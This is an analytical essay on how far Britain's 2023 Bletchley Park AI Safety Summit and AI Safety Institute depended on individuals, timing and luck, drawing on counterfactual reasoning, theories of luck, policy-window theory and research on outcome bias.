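# How far Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute depended on individuals, timing and luck

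## What Britain did in 2023 and who was involved

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War. It was the first international summit on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Delegations came from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union, and the heads of several leading AI companies also attended. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a government body that examines the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities. It was the first such body, though the United States announced its own in the same week.

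A year before the summit opened, Sunak had been in office for seven days, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and British policy was to leave AI to existing regulators. Participants and observers disagree about how much of what followed depended on a few individuals and on when they happened to be in post.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. British officials took up the phrase in mid-2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit's joint statement, published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some specialised systems that could do harm. In 2023 the definition covered GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

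In *pre-deployment testing*, an outside body examines a model before the company releases it. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, explained the case for it to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house. Clifford thought that was responsible but doubted it would happen again, because OpenAI had no serious rival then and every month of testing would now mean a month of lost sales. Companies also lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that a state can bring to such tests.

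The *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that worked on severe risks from advanced AI before governments did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the community's concerns in Britain back to about 2012. The Centre is itself part of that community. Parliament's work on AI in those years was mostly about bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. *Effective altruism*, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, has been a large source of money and staff for AI safety work, though many people in AI safety have no connection with it.

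### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Sunak became prime minister on 25 October 2022, the third person to hold the office that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Under the policy Sunak inherited from Boris Johnson's government, existing regulators would lightly regulate the uses of AI in their own fields and leave the underlying technology alone. His own white paper of March 2023 kept this approach. Ministers called it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, because they feared stifling innovation. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of anything larger than GPT-4 for six months. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, was among those who signed it.

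On 24 April the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had procured Britain's Covid vaccines. Its brief included safety from the start, but safety was not the first priority. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities and adopt the technology widely. The Taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Clifford advised on its development while ministers looked for a chair.

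A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Anthropic is another American developer, and DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The UK government's official account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. On 30 May all three men signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

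On 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington, the UK government announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety that autumn. On 18 June, it named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. This second announcement said that safety research ahead of the summit would be a key focus for the coming months, and that AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

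In August Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a diplomat, as representatives to prepare the summit. On 4 September the government published five objectives for the meeting, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. On 7 September it renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that month, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the Taskforce now had an advisory board. Its members included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

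Sunak announced the Institute in a speech on 26 October. Four days later President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the American government when they train potentially dangerous models. The summit opened two days later, less than five months after Sunak announced it.

### The people

Sunak, a former chancellor with many connections in Silicon Valley, called the summit and chaired the session at which governments and companies agreed on testing.

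Hogarth chaired the Taskforce and then the Institute. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI.

Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found technology companies, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. He advised on the Taskforce in spring 2023, became the prime minister's representative in August and was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board by September. His work for the summit ended on 10 November, as he had always intended.

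Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI in Downing Street from 2023 to 2024. He had previously co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. Before that, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), he advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and then was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union.

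Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former AI researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, was senior policy adviser to the technology secretary. He left the civil service in August 2024, and Clifford then said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the state's new strength in AI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

More than one biography credits its subject with the summit and the Institute. The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, describes him as leading an AI strategy that included both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits him with co-creating the summit and co-founding the Institute. Both may well be right, since several people can build one thing, but such biographies are poor evidence of who was indispensable.

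### What the summit produced

In his speech closing the summit, Sunak claimed four achievements: the Bletchley Declaration, a scientific report, an agreement on testing, and a promise to meet again (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

All 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Declaration. It recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and places a strong responsibility for safety on the companies developing the models. It also covers bias, privacy and fairness, but commits nobody to a specific measure. Clifford conceded to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had to keep it "relatively high-level", but he thought getting American and Chinese signatures on the same document justified this.

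The report was to set out what scientists know about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Bengio would lead the writing, and experts from the participating countries would advise him. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Like the panel's reports, this one would summarise existing research and not recommend policy.

The testing agreement had a much shorter list of parties: ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft (*Safety Testing*, UK government, 2023). China did not join. Cuéllar (2023), who attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrongly wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that all 28 governments had joined, including China. Clifford said the organisers had always reserved that session for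 like-minded countries, so China's absence did not reflect a quarrel. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets anyway. The parties agreed that tests should take place both before and after release, and that governments would build up their own capacity to run them, "depending on their circumstances".

South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France to hold the next full one a year later.

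The Institute was Britain's contribution to the testing agreement. It took over the Taskforce's safety research and kept Hogarth as chair, while the work on using AI in public services stayed in the technology department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Its job was to test advanced models, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies and the public, but it had no powers over anyone. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), specified that the Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

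The Bletchley Park summit created no new legal obligations. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a report for *Time* magazine, Perrigo (2023) observed that officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Several participants argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists both ideas as matters for later summits. Sunak expected binding requirements to become necessary, but he had argued the week before the summit that governments could not sensibly legislate for a technology they did not yet understand and first had to build the capacity to understand it.

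Some observers thought the summit focused on the wrong subject. One academic in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* objected that the emphasis on frontier AI gave ministers an excuse to delay regulating already well-established harms. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told Perrigo that industry had captured the whole conversation. She welcomed the addition of nearer-term risks to the agenda late in the preparations.

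### Four outcomes, and the question of luck

"Bletchley" refers to at least four different events, and different people had to agree to each, so one explanation doesn't cover them all.

The first is that Britain held a summit on AI at all. The idea was older than Sunak's government. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI. A prime minister could call such a meeting on his own authority, but it would have been embarrassing if the guests hadn't come.

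As host, Britain had the first say over the summit's subject, though 27 other countries had to accept the wording of the declaration. It could have chosen jobs, copyright, elections or investment instead of safety. The G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already discussing AI, and Clifford considered putting safety at the centre of an international agenda an accomplishment in itself.

Ministers could decide the Institute's form without other countries' agreement. They chose a team of technical researchers inside government, with the prime minister's backing and no legal powers, though they could have given the work to a university, a regulator or a standards body.

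Access to unreleased models was the one outcome Britain could not secure by decree or by negotiating with other governments, because private companies, most of them American, controlled it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised early or priority access in June, and Perrigo pointed out that Sunak did not explain whether or how the November agreement went further. He also did not specify whether governments would receive a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, or only be able to send it questions. The promise did lead to testing. After almost eight months of operation, counting its time as the Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before deployment.

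A factor that explains one of these may not explain another. For example, an adviser's contacts in the AI safety community might explain the summit's subject but have no bearing on whether the Chinese delegation attended.

Observers at the time thought the summit could have gone worse. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, Gill wrote that success was "by no means a foregone conclusion". Important guests confirmed very late, and American announcements in the same week could have made Britain look lightweight. Gill placed the results at the upper end of what had seemed plausible a fortnight earlier. Clifford, who had every reason to credit good planning, similarly told MPs that the outcomes were "probably at the upper end of what we hoped for".

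If both men are right, anyone drawing lessons from the episode has to be careful, because it is a single case that turned out near the best of the possible outcomes. A government considering its own institute can't be sure from Britain's example that it could manage without a prime minister who takes a personal interest. A foundation that pays to place experts in ministries can't be sure that they influence policy, since the advisers of 2023 may have changed the government's mind or may have arrived after ChatGPT had already changed it.

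## How to tell luck from strategy in a historical case

The claim that the advisers changed the government's mind implies that ministers would have stuck to the March 2023 white paper without them. The claims that Britain owed its summit to Sunak, or that the summit's success was lucky, also depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Nobody can observe those alternatives, but philosophers, political scientists and psychologists have worked out what such claims mean, what can support them and how people tend to get them wrong.

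### Would it have happened anyway?

An outcome *counterfactually depends* on a factor if it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without that factor. People often argue about history this way. Political scientist Jack Levy cites the common claims that America would have had no civil war without slavery, and that it would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president instead of George W. Bush.

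The test goes wrong when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose two marksmen fire at the same moment and either bullet is enough to kill. The victim would still have died if either man had held his fire, so the death depends on neither of them, although together they killed him.

In a variant of the case, the second marksman holds his fire because the first has already shot. The death did not depend on the first marksman, because the second would have fired otherwise. This variant is probably more common in politics, since a government has little reason to call a summit that another government has just called. If some other country was ready to host the first AI safety summit, then whether one took place did not depend on Sunak, even though he called it.

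One remedy is to remove the candidate causes together as well as one at a time. If neither marksman fires, the victim lives. Another is to describe the outcome more exactly. "Some government holds a summit on AI safety by the end of 2025" might have had several sufficient causes, while "Britain holds one in November 2023" might have depended on one man. Which description to use depends on what the person asking cares about, and someone who thinks the early date mattered needs the narrower one. But a narrow enough description, such as a summit in that particular house on those particular days, makes everyone indispensable, including whoever checked the diary.

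### Rules for imagining a different 2023

Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) argues that there are only two ways to support a causal claim when experiments are impossible. An analyst can find other real cases that resemble the one being studied but lack the supposed cause, or can imagine the same case without that cause and argue about what would have happened.

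To separate the effects of several causes, an analyst needs enough cases to compare. The usual measure is the number of *degrees of freedom*, which is the number of cases minus the number of explanatory factors minus one. If it is negative, the cases alone cannot separate the factors' effects. A single case gives minus one even with only one factor. Britain in 2023 is a single case with at least four candidate factors (Sunak, Hogarth, the advisers and the calendar), which gives minus four at best. However many documents historians find about it, they will have to add other cases, real or imagined, before they can estimate how much each factor contributed.

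Many historians dislike counterfactual arguments, which rely on imagined cases. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), an essay in the journal *World Politics*, replies that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence. Fearon was more guarded. He argued that people who make causal claims about single cases already use counterfactuals and should do so openly, but he did not say whether the method works well enough to be relied on.

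Fearon's first step is to name the alternative. "Sunak caused the summit" is incomplete until the speaker says what would have happened otherwise, such as no summit, a later one, or one about jobs. The analyst then has to show why that alternative would have followed, using known facts and an independently supported general principle. Fearon's main example is Stephen Van Evera's explanation of the First World War. Van Evera blamed a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European generals and politicians that striking first would bring an enormous advantage. Without that belief, he argued, governments would have mobilised more slowly and had time to correct mistakes, and the crisis of July 1914 would probably have remained a minor Balkan quarrel. Van Evera's general principle is that leaders act rationally on what they believe.

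The imagined change must also be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. Fearon calls this *cotenability*, a term he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Scott Sagan criticized Van Evera on these grounds, because removing the cult of the offensive would have changed other things about 1914. Sagan argued that the great powers had chosen offensive plans partly to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, their threats on behalf of those allies would have been less believable, and war might have come about in another way.

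Small changes usually pass this test more easily than large ones. Fearon expected that varying a specific policy decision would be more plausible than varying nationalism, especially where there is evidence that leaders weighed several options. It is easier to imagine Sunak turning down a proposal for a summit than 2023 without public alarm about AI. Replacing Sunak falls somewhere in between, because a new prime minister brings new staff and might not have kept his AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, in Downing Street.

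Fearon argued that whether an event was inevitable has no direct bearing on whether it caused what came after. He was rejecting a common objection, which he found in the work of the philosopher Jon Elster, that it makes no sense to imagine the absence of something that had to happen. Sunak's rise could have been certain and still have caused the summit. But if it was certain, the summit's dependence on him was not a matter of luck.

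Showing that one person mattered more than another is harder than showing that either mattered. Fearon wrote that to show A was a more important cause than B, an analyst has to imagine one case with A but not B and another with B but not A, then argue that the outcome was more likely in the first. Anyone who ranks Sunak above the advisers therefore needs a view about what he would have done without them and what they would have achieved under another prime minister.

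Counterfactual dependence also counts too many things as causes. Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Mark Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have been different. Perhaps the First World War would then never have happened, but it seems silly to call her nose a cause of it. One of Fearon's answers is that a cause must also make the outcome noticeably more likely than the other things that could have followed. Cleopatra's nose doesn't meet this condition, because even given its actual length, the chance of a world war in 1914 was almost zero. An accident can meet it. In an example Fearon borrows, a king dies of a monkey bite and his successor starts a war. The bite may well be a cause of that war, even though it was pure chance.

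### What makes a success lucky

Philosophers disagree about what luck is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories into those based on probability, on nearby possibilities, on lack of control, and on mixtures of these. Lack of control is not enough by itself to make an event lucky, since nobody controls the sunrise and it isn't a matter of luck.

The *modal* account of luck, which is based on nearby possibilities, is mainly the work of Duncan Pritchard. His paper *The modal account of luck* (2014) defines an event as lucky if it happens but does not happen in close possible worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is close if getting there would take only a small change. A lottery win is lucky because the winner would have lost if a few balls had fallen differently. The sunrise is not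 lucky, because stopping it would take an enormous change.

Pritchard has measured luck in two ways. *On luck and modality*, which criticises all the modal theories, recounts that in 2005 he counted an event as lucky only if it did not happen in at least half of the close possible worlds. The paper objects that somebody who survives a round of Russian roulette is lucky despite surviving in five worlds out of six. In 2014 Pritchard looked instead at how close the nearest world is in which the event does not happen. The paper points out that this measure makes everybody who loses a lottery terribly unlucky, because a few balls falling differently would have made them rich. Most people would call them slightly unlucky at most.

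Historians can use both measures if they keep them separate. A single refused invitation could have embarrassed a summit, even if a refusal was very unlikely. Or a summit could have faced only small obstacles, but so many that it would usually fail.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a more damaging objection to Pritchard's account. In her story, Sophie is dying and wants to bury her treasure in the north-west corner of her island, in a spot where roses will grow. Only one patch of soil there is suitable, so she buries it in that patch. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing of this, comes to the same corner to plant a rose bush. He is good at judging soil, so he digs in the same patch and finds the treasure. Lackey regards this as a clear case of luck. But given the soil, the roses and the two people's tastes, Vincent finds the treasure in every close world, so on Pritchard's account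 he was not lucky.

Neil Levy, in *What, and where, luck is*, answers that the luck comes before the discovery, and that the discovery itself is fortunate rather than lucky. Carter and Peterson, in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, think we should consider all possible worlds, not only the nearest, while giving less weight to the more distant ones. Vincent doesn't dig in many of those. *On luck and modality* replies that this makes almost everything very lucky, because for nearly any event there are many worlds in which the people involved died beforehand.

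The paper concludes that whether Vincent's find counts as luck depends on which starting conditions are held fixed, and that nobody has a principled rule for choosing them. The find is guaranteed if Sophie's choice of spot and Vincent's plans are fixed, but he could easily have missed it if the depth of the hole is allowed to vary. Statisticians have a similar difficulty, called the reference class problem. Their estimate of a man's chance of catching a disease can be very different depending on whether they count him among the whole population or among people exposed to it.

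Any claim about luck needs a starting date. The summit looks fairly robust from June 2023, when Sunak was in office and eager to host, but fragile from September 2022, when he held no office, and both descriptions can be true. The *ex ante chance* of an outcome is its probability judged from what could be known beforehand, so it also varies with the date. The best evidence for it is a forecast written down at the time, though people seldom record one.

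*An account of luck, fortune, and fate* (2026) bases its theory on the difference between events that depend on skill and events that do not. Political successes usually depend both on skilled people and on circumstances those people did not choose.

### Prepared proposals and unplanned openings

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, describes how the two combine. Kingdon based the book largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He pictured government as three streams that flow mostly independently. The first is problems that officials notice, often because of a crisis or a striking new statistic. The second is proposals, which specialists draft, discuss and revise for years, whether or not anybody in power is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes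 of minister and shifts in the public mood.

A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Some windows open on schedule, with a budget or a new government, and others open because of an accident. They usually close before anyone could develop a serious proposal from scratch, so the proposals that get adopted tend to be those that already existed. *Policy entrepreneurs* is Kingdon's term for the people who keep a proposal ready and push it when a window opens.

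On this account, the entrepreneur's readiness and the opening are both necessary, but the entrepreneur controls only the readiness. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global AI summit in London, but there was no opening for it. A government alarmed by ChatGPT but without a proposal ready may miss the opportunity, or adopt whatever somebody offers.

The theory fits past events a little too easily, because once a government has adopted a policy, anybody can say that a window must have been open. To use the theory well, a historian needs evidence from before the result was known, such as drafts written before the crisis they were later said to answer. The historian also needs to look for windows that nobody used and good proposals that never found one, though these failures leave fewer records. If fifty groups each keep a proposal ready and two of them find a window, later accounts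 of how to influence governments will come from those two.

### When leaders matter

The arrival of a new leader is one of the most common reasons a policy window opens. Economists have tested whether leaders in general, rather than any one leader, change a country's course. Simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading, because leaders often leave office for reasons related to how the country is doing. American voters, for example, are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom.

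Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the difficulty by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash should have nothing to do with the state of the economy. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since conditions in the country might have provoked them. They used 57 of the other 77 deaths, because some lacked usable growth figures and a few came too soon after an earlier leader's death in the same country.

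Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death. Losing a bad leader should help a country and losing a good one should hurt it, so they measured the size of the change in growth rather than its direction. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around a death than it normally does in that country, and the ratio of the two (both expressed as variances) should be about 1. They found a ratio of 1.31, from which they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

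The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, a ratio that high would still turn up by chance about 6% of the time. In a second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, the figure was under 2%. Among the 47 leaders who had served for at least two years, the two tests gave 4% and 0.4%. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths had caused it.

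The effect came from autocrats. Across 29 deaths of autocratic leaders the ratio was 1.62, equivalent to about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. Across 22 deaths in democracies it was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Among the autocracies, the effect appeared only in those without political parties, where it was strong. Jones and Olken took this as support for the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals can matter a great deal where institutions do not constrain them.

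This does not mean that democratic leaders are interchangeable, because twenty-two deaths is a small sample and economic growth is very hard for anyone to change. Jones and Olken remarked that one might believe leaders can influence policies long before believing that they can influence growth. When they looked at some policies directly, they found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no persuasive evidence that leaders affected government spending, trade or armed conflict.

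The study also compares each leader only with the successor. If the two are much alike, growth will not change, however powerful the office is. In Jones and Olken's model, the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1 shrinks as successive leaders become more alike, reaching zero if they are identical. When a prime minister dies, the same party usually picks the replacement, so some of the difference between autocracies and democracies could come from the choice of successor rather than limits on the leader's power.

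In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) point out that Jones and Olken's result, an average over 57 deaths, also cannot establish any one leader's effect on growth. They estimated the contribution to growth of every national leader since 1950. Few of the contributions were statistically significant, and they concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth.

Applying the study to Bletchley Park takes some extrapolation, because it covers no summits or research institutes. If Weber was right, a leader's personal influence on a decision depends on how many people could have blocked it, whatever the country's constitution. So Sunak's personal interest could have mattered a great deal to whether the summit happened and what form the Institute took, which ministers could settle among themselves. It should have mattered less to the declaration and to access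 to models, where outsiders had to agree.

### Judging a decision by its result

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. This is called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments, mostly on undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania.

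In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a man of 55 with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.7 of a point. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result ought to affect the rating. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

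The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey turned to simple bets, in which there is nothing more to know. Forty people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. Giving up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 when the gambler won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings even changed with the result of a bet the gambler had turned down. In another experiment, participants gave lower ratings for likely future competence to doctors whose patients had done badly, although participants had been told that the doctor had all the available information and did not perform the operation.

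The last experiment tested whether people judge a decision-maker more by results than by reasoning. The 111 subjects, students in a course on decision making, read about a fellow student who drew a card from each of two decks and won $20 for each red card. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one version the student drew from the unknown deck first, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another the student did the same and lost both times. Switching made more sense for the loser, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is mostly black, while a red card is a reason to stay with it. Yet after reading about the winner, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose on their behalf and 1 became less willing. After reading about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

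The first experiment had only twenty students, but its result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their main predictions in advance and repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large by the standards of psychology, though they come from a single scenario. Unlike in the original, most participants thought that the result *should* count, but the 44 who leaned the other way still rated the successful decision higher. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related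 finding, that chance results sway people's views of how ethical a decision was.

Baron and Hershey allowed that a good result is some reason to think a decision was sound if the person judging it does not know what the decision maker knew. Results are also informative when similar decisions are made many times. The organisers of a summit know things that outsiders do not, such as what foreign governments have told them in private, so a summit's success is some evidence that they planned it well. But the 2023 summit happened only once, so there is no series of similar decisions to judge it by.

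Memory adds a second distortion. Baron and Hershey describe earlier work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who told people how a story had ended and asked them how likely that ending would have seemed to others who didn't know it. Their estimates were too high. People who worked on a successful project are therefore likely to remember its success as more probable than it seemed at the time.

### An invented example

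In the following example the group, the leaders and all the numbers are invented. They are not estimates of anything that happened in Britain.

In a hypothetical case, a group wants its government to found a new institute. There is a 20% chance that the next leader will have a personal interest in the subject. The group cannot affect who takes office, but it can prepare by drafting the plan, finding the staff and winning over officials. Preparation raises the chance of getting the institute from 30% to 80% under an interested leader, and from 2% to 10% under anybody else.

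| | Interested leader (20% likely) | Any other leader (80% likely) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With preparation | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Without preparation | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by each leader's chance of taking office. With preparation, the interested leader contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% and the others 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, for a total of 24%. Without preparation, the total is 6% plus 1.6%, or 7.6%.

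Preparation more than triples the chance of success, so the group is right to prepare unless doing so is very expensive. It will still fail about three times in four. Two thirds of the successes that follow preparation (16 out of 24) come under the interested leader, whom the group did nothing to put in office. A group that prepares and succeeds has therefore made a good decision and been very lucky. Few people will ask for advice from a group that prepared just as well but failed under an uninterested leader, even though its decision was equally good.

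If half of all such groups prepare, 76% of the successful groups and 45% of the unsuccessful ones will have prepared. An outsider who does not know whether a group prepared can therefore take success as fair evidence that it did, but failure is very weak evidence that it did not.

The starting date matters here, as it did for Vincent. Before anybody knows who the leader will be, a prepared group has a 24% chance, and its success would count as lucky even on Pritchard's stricter 2005 measure. On the day after the interested leader takes office, the chance is 80%, and the same success would no longer count as lucky on that measure.

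Shares of credit for a success can add up to more than 100%. In a hypothetical set of 100 prepared groups under interested leaders, 80 succeed. Without preparation 30 would have succeeded, so if preparation never does any harm, 50 of the 80 successes (62.5%) needed it. With other leaders only 10 would have succeeded, so by the same reasoning 70 of the 80 (87.5%) needed the leader. The two shares add up to 150% because many of the successes needed both. A leader and an adviser can therefore both be right that the institute would not exist without them. By Fearon's test the leader matters more in this example, since an interested leader without preparation gives a 30% chance of success and preparation without an interested leader gives only 10%.

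This argument depends on what "any other leader" means, because the 10% is an average that could cover very different people. Suppose that one in four of the other possible leaders is mildly curious about the subject and would give a prepared group a 34% chance, while the other three would give it 2%. The average is still 10%, but if the interested leader had suddenly been lost, one particular person would have taken over. The chance would have dropped from 80% to 34% under a curious successor, or to 2% under an indifferent one. If the runner-up had been just as interested as the winner, it would have stayed at 80%, and the institute would not have depended on the winner at all.

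The amount of luck also depends on how many of the plausible leaders would have been interested. If half had been, rather than a fifth, a prepared group's chance at the outset would have been 45% instead of 24%. Estimating how much depended on Sunak therefore requires working out who else could have been prime minister in the spring of 2023, how likely each of them was, and what each would have done with the same proposal.

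## Official documents before and after the change of course

The documents Sunak's government published in 2023 are dated, and hindsight cannot have coloured them. They cannot establish what another prime minister would have done with the same proposal. Press officers also write to persuade. Because a white paper takes months to draft, ministers may have settled on a view well before the text was published. Texts can also change after publication. The online white paper was corrected in July 2023, although the correction only reworded some consultation questions.

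### How the wording changed

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's white paper of 29 March 2023, set out ministers' view that it was premature to regulate foundation models. Taken alone, that view makes the rest of the year look like a U-turn.

Other passages fit that story less well. Ministers planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as biological threats and existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. They suggested that companies might one day have a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and asked the public whether computing power was a sensible measure. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, responded to the technology department's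 consultation in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*. It welcomed ministers' view that foundation models might need different rules from other AI.

Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, a trade-press report on Sunak's meeting with the AI companies in May, said this was the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat. That may be true of Sunak himself, but his government had published the idea eight weeks earlier, though only as one example in a box about risk assessment, deep inside a long document. Quite possibly no minister gave it much thought.

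The Taskforce got its £100 million in April, but ministers had already announced it on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of foreign and defence policy. They got the idea of building national capability in this field from the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Council sent ministers a memo urging them to act quickly. Adrian Joseph, a Council member and executive at the telecoms company BT, later told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models, as Tech Monitor reported.

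The AI Council followed up with a briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), which lists seven jobs for a national capability. The first is to provide a "proving ground" for testing what models can and cannot do, which the cover note says should happen before deployment. The others include raising productivity, supporting open research and giving the security services access to the best systems. The Council worried about bias, false information, loss of privacy, job losses and monopoly. So a group with no particular focus on human extinction was proposing that the state test models before anyone used them, two months before Hogarth's appointment. However, it meant testing for general reliability rather than for the dangerous abilities that the Institute later looked for.

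The announcement of 24 April reads like a response to the Council. The UK government expected the first pilots in public services within six months and cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but by safety she meant something close to product quality. She argued that the public and business would not adopt the technology unless they trusted it.

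Seven weeks later, the purpose of the £100 million had changed to AI safety, with no increase in funding. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an audience of technology companies on 12 June that, with this money for the Taskforce, Britain was dedicating more to AI safety than any other government. He also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and mentioned that pioneers of AI were warning of "the most extreme risks of all".

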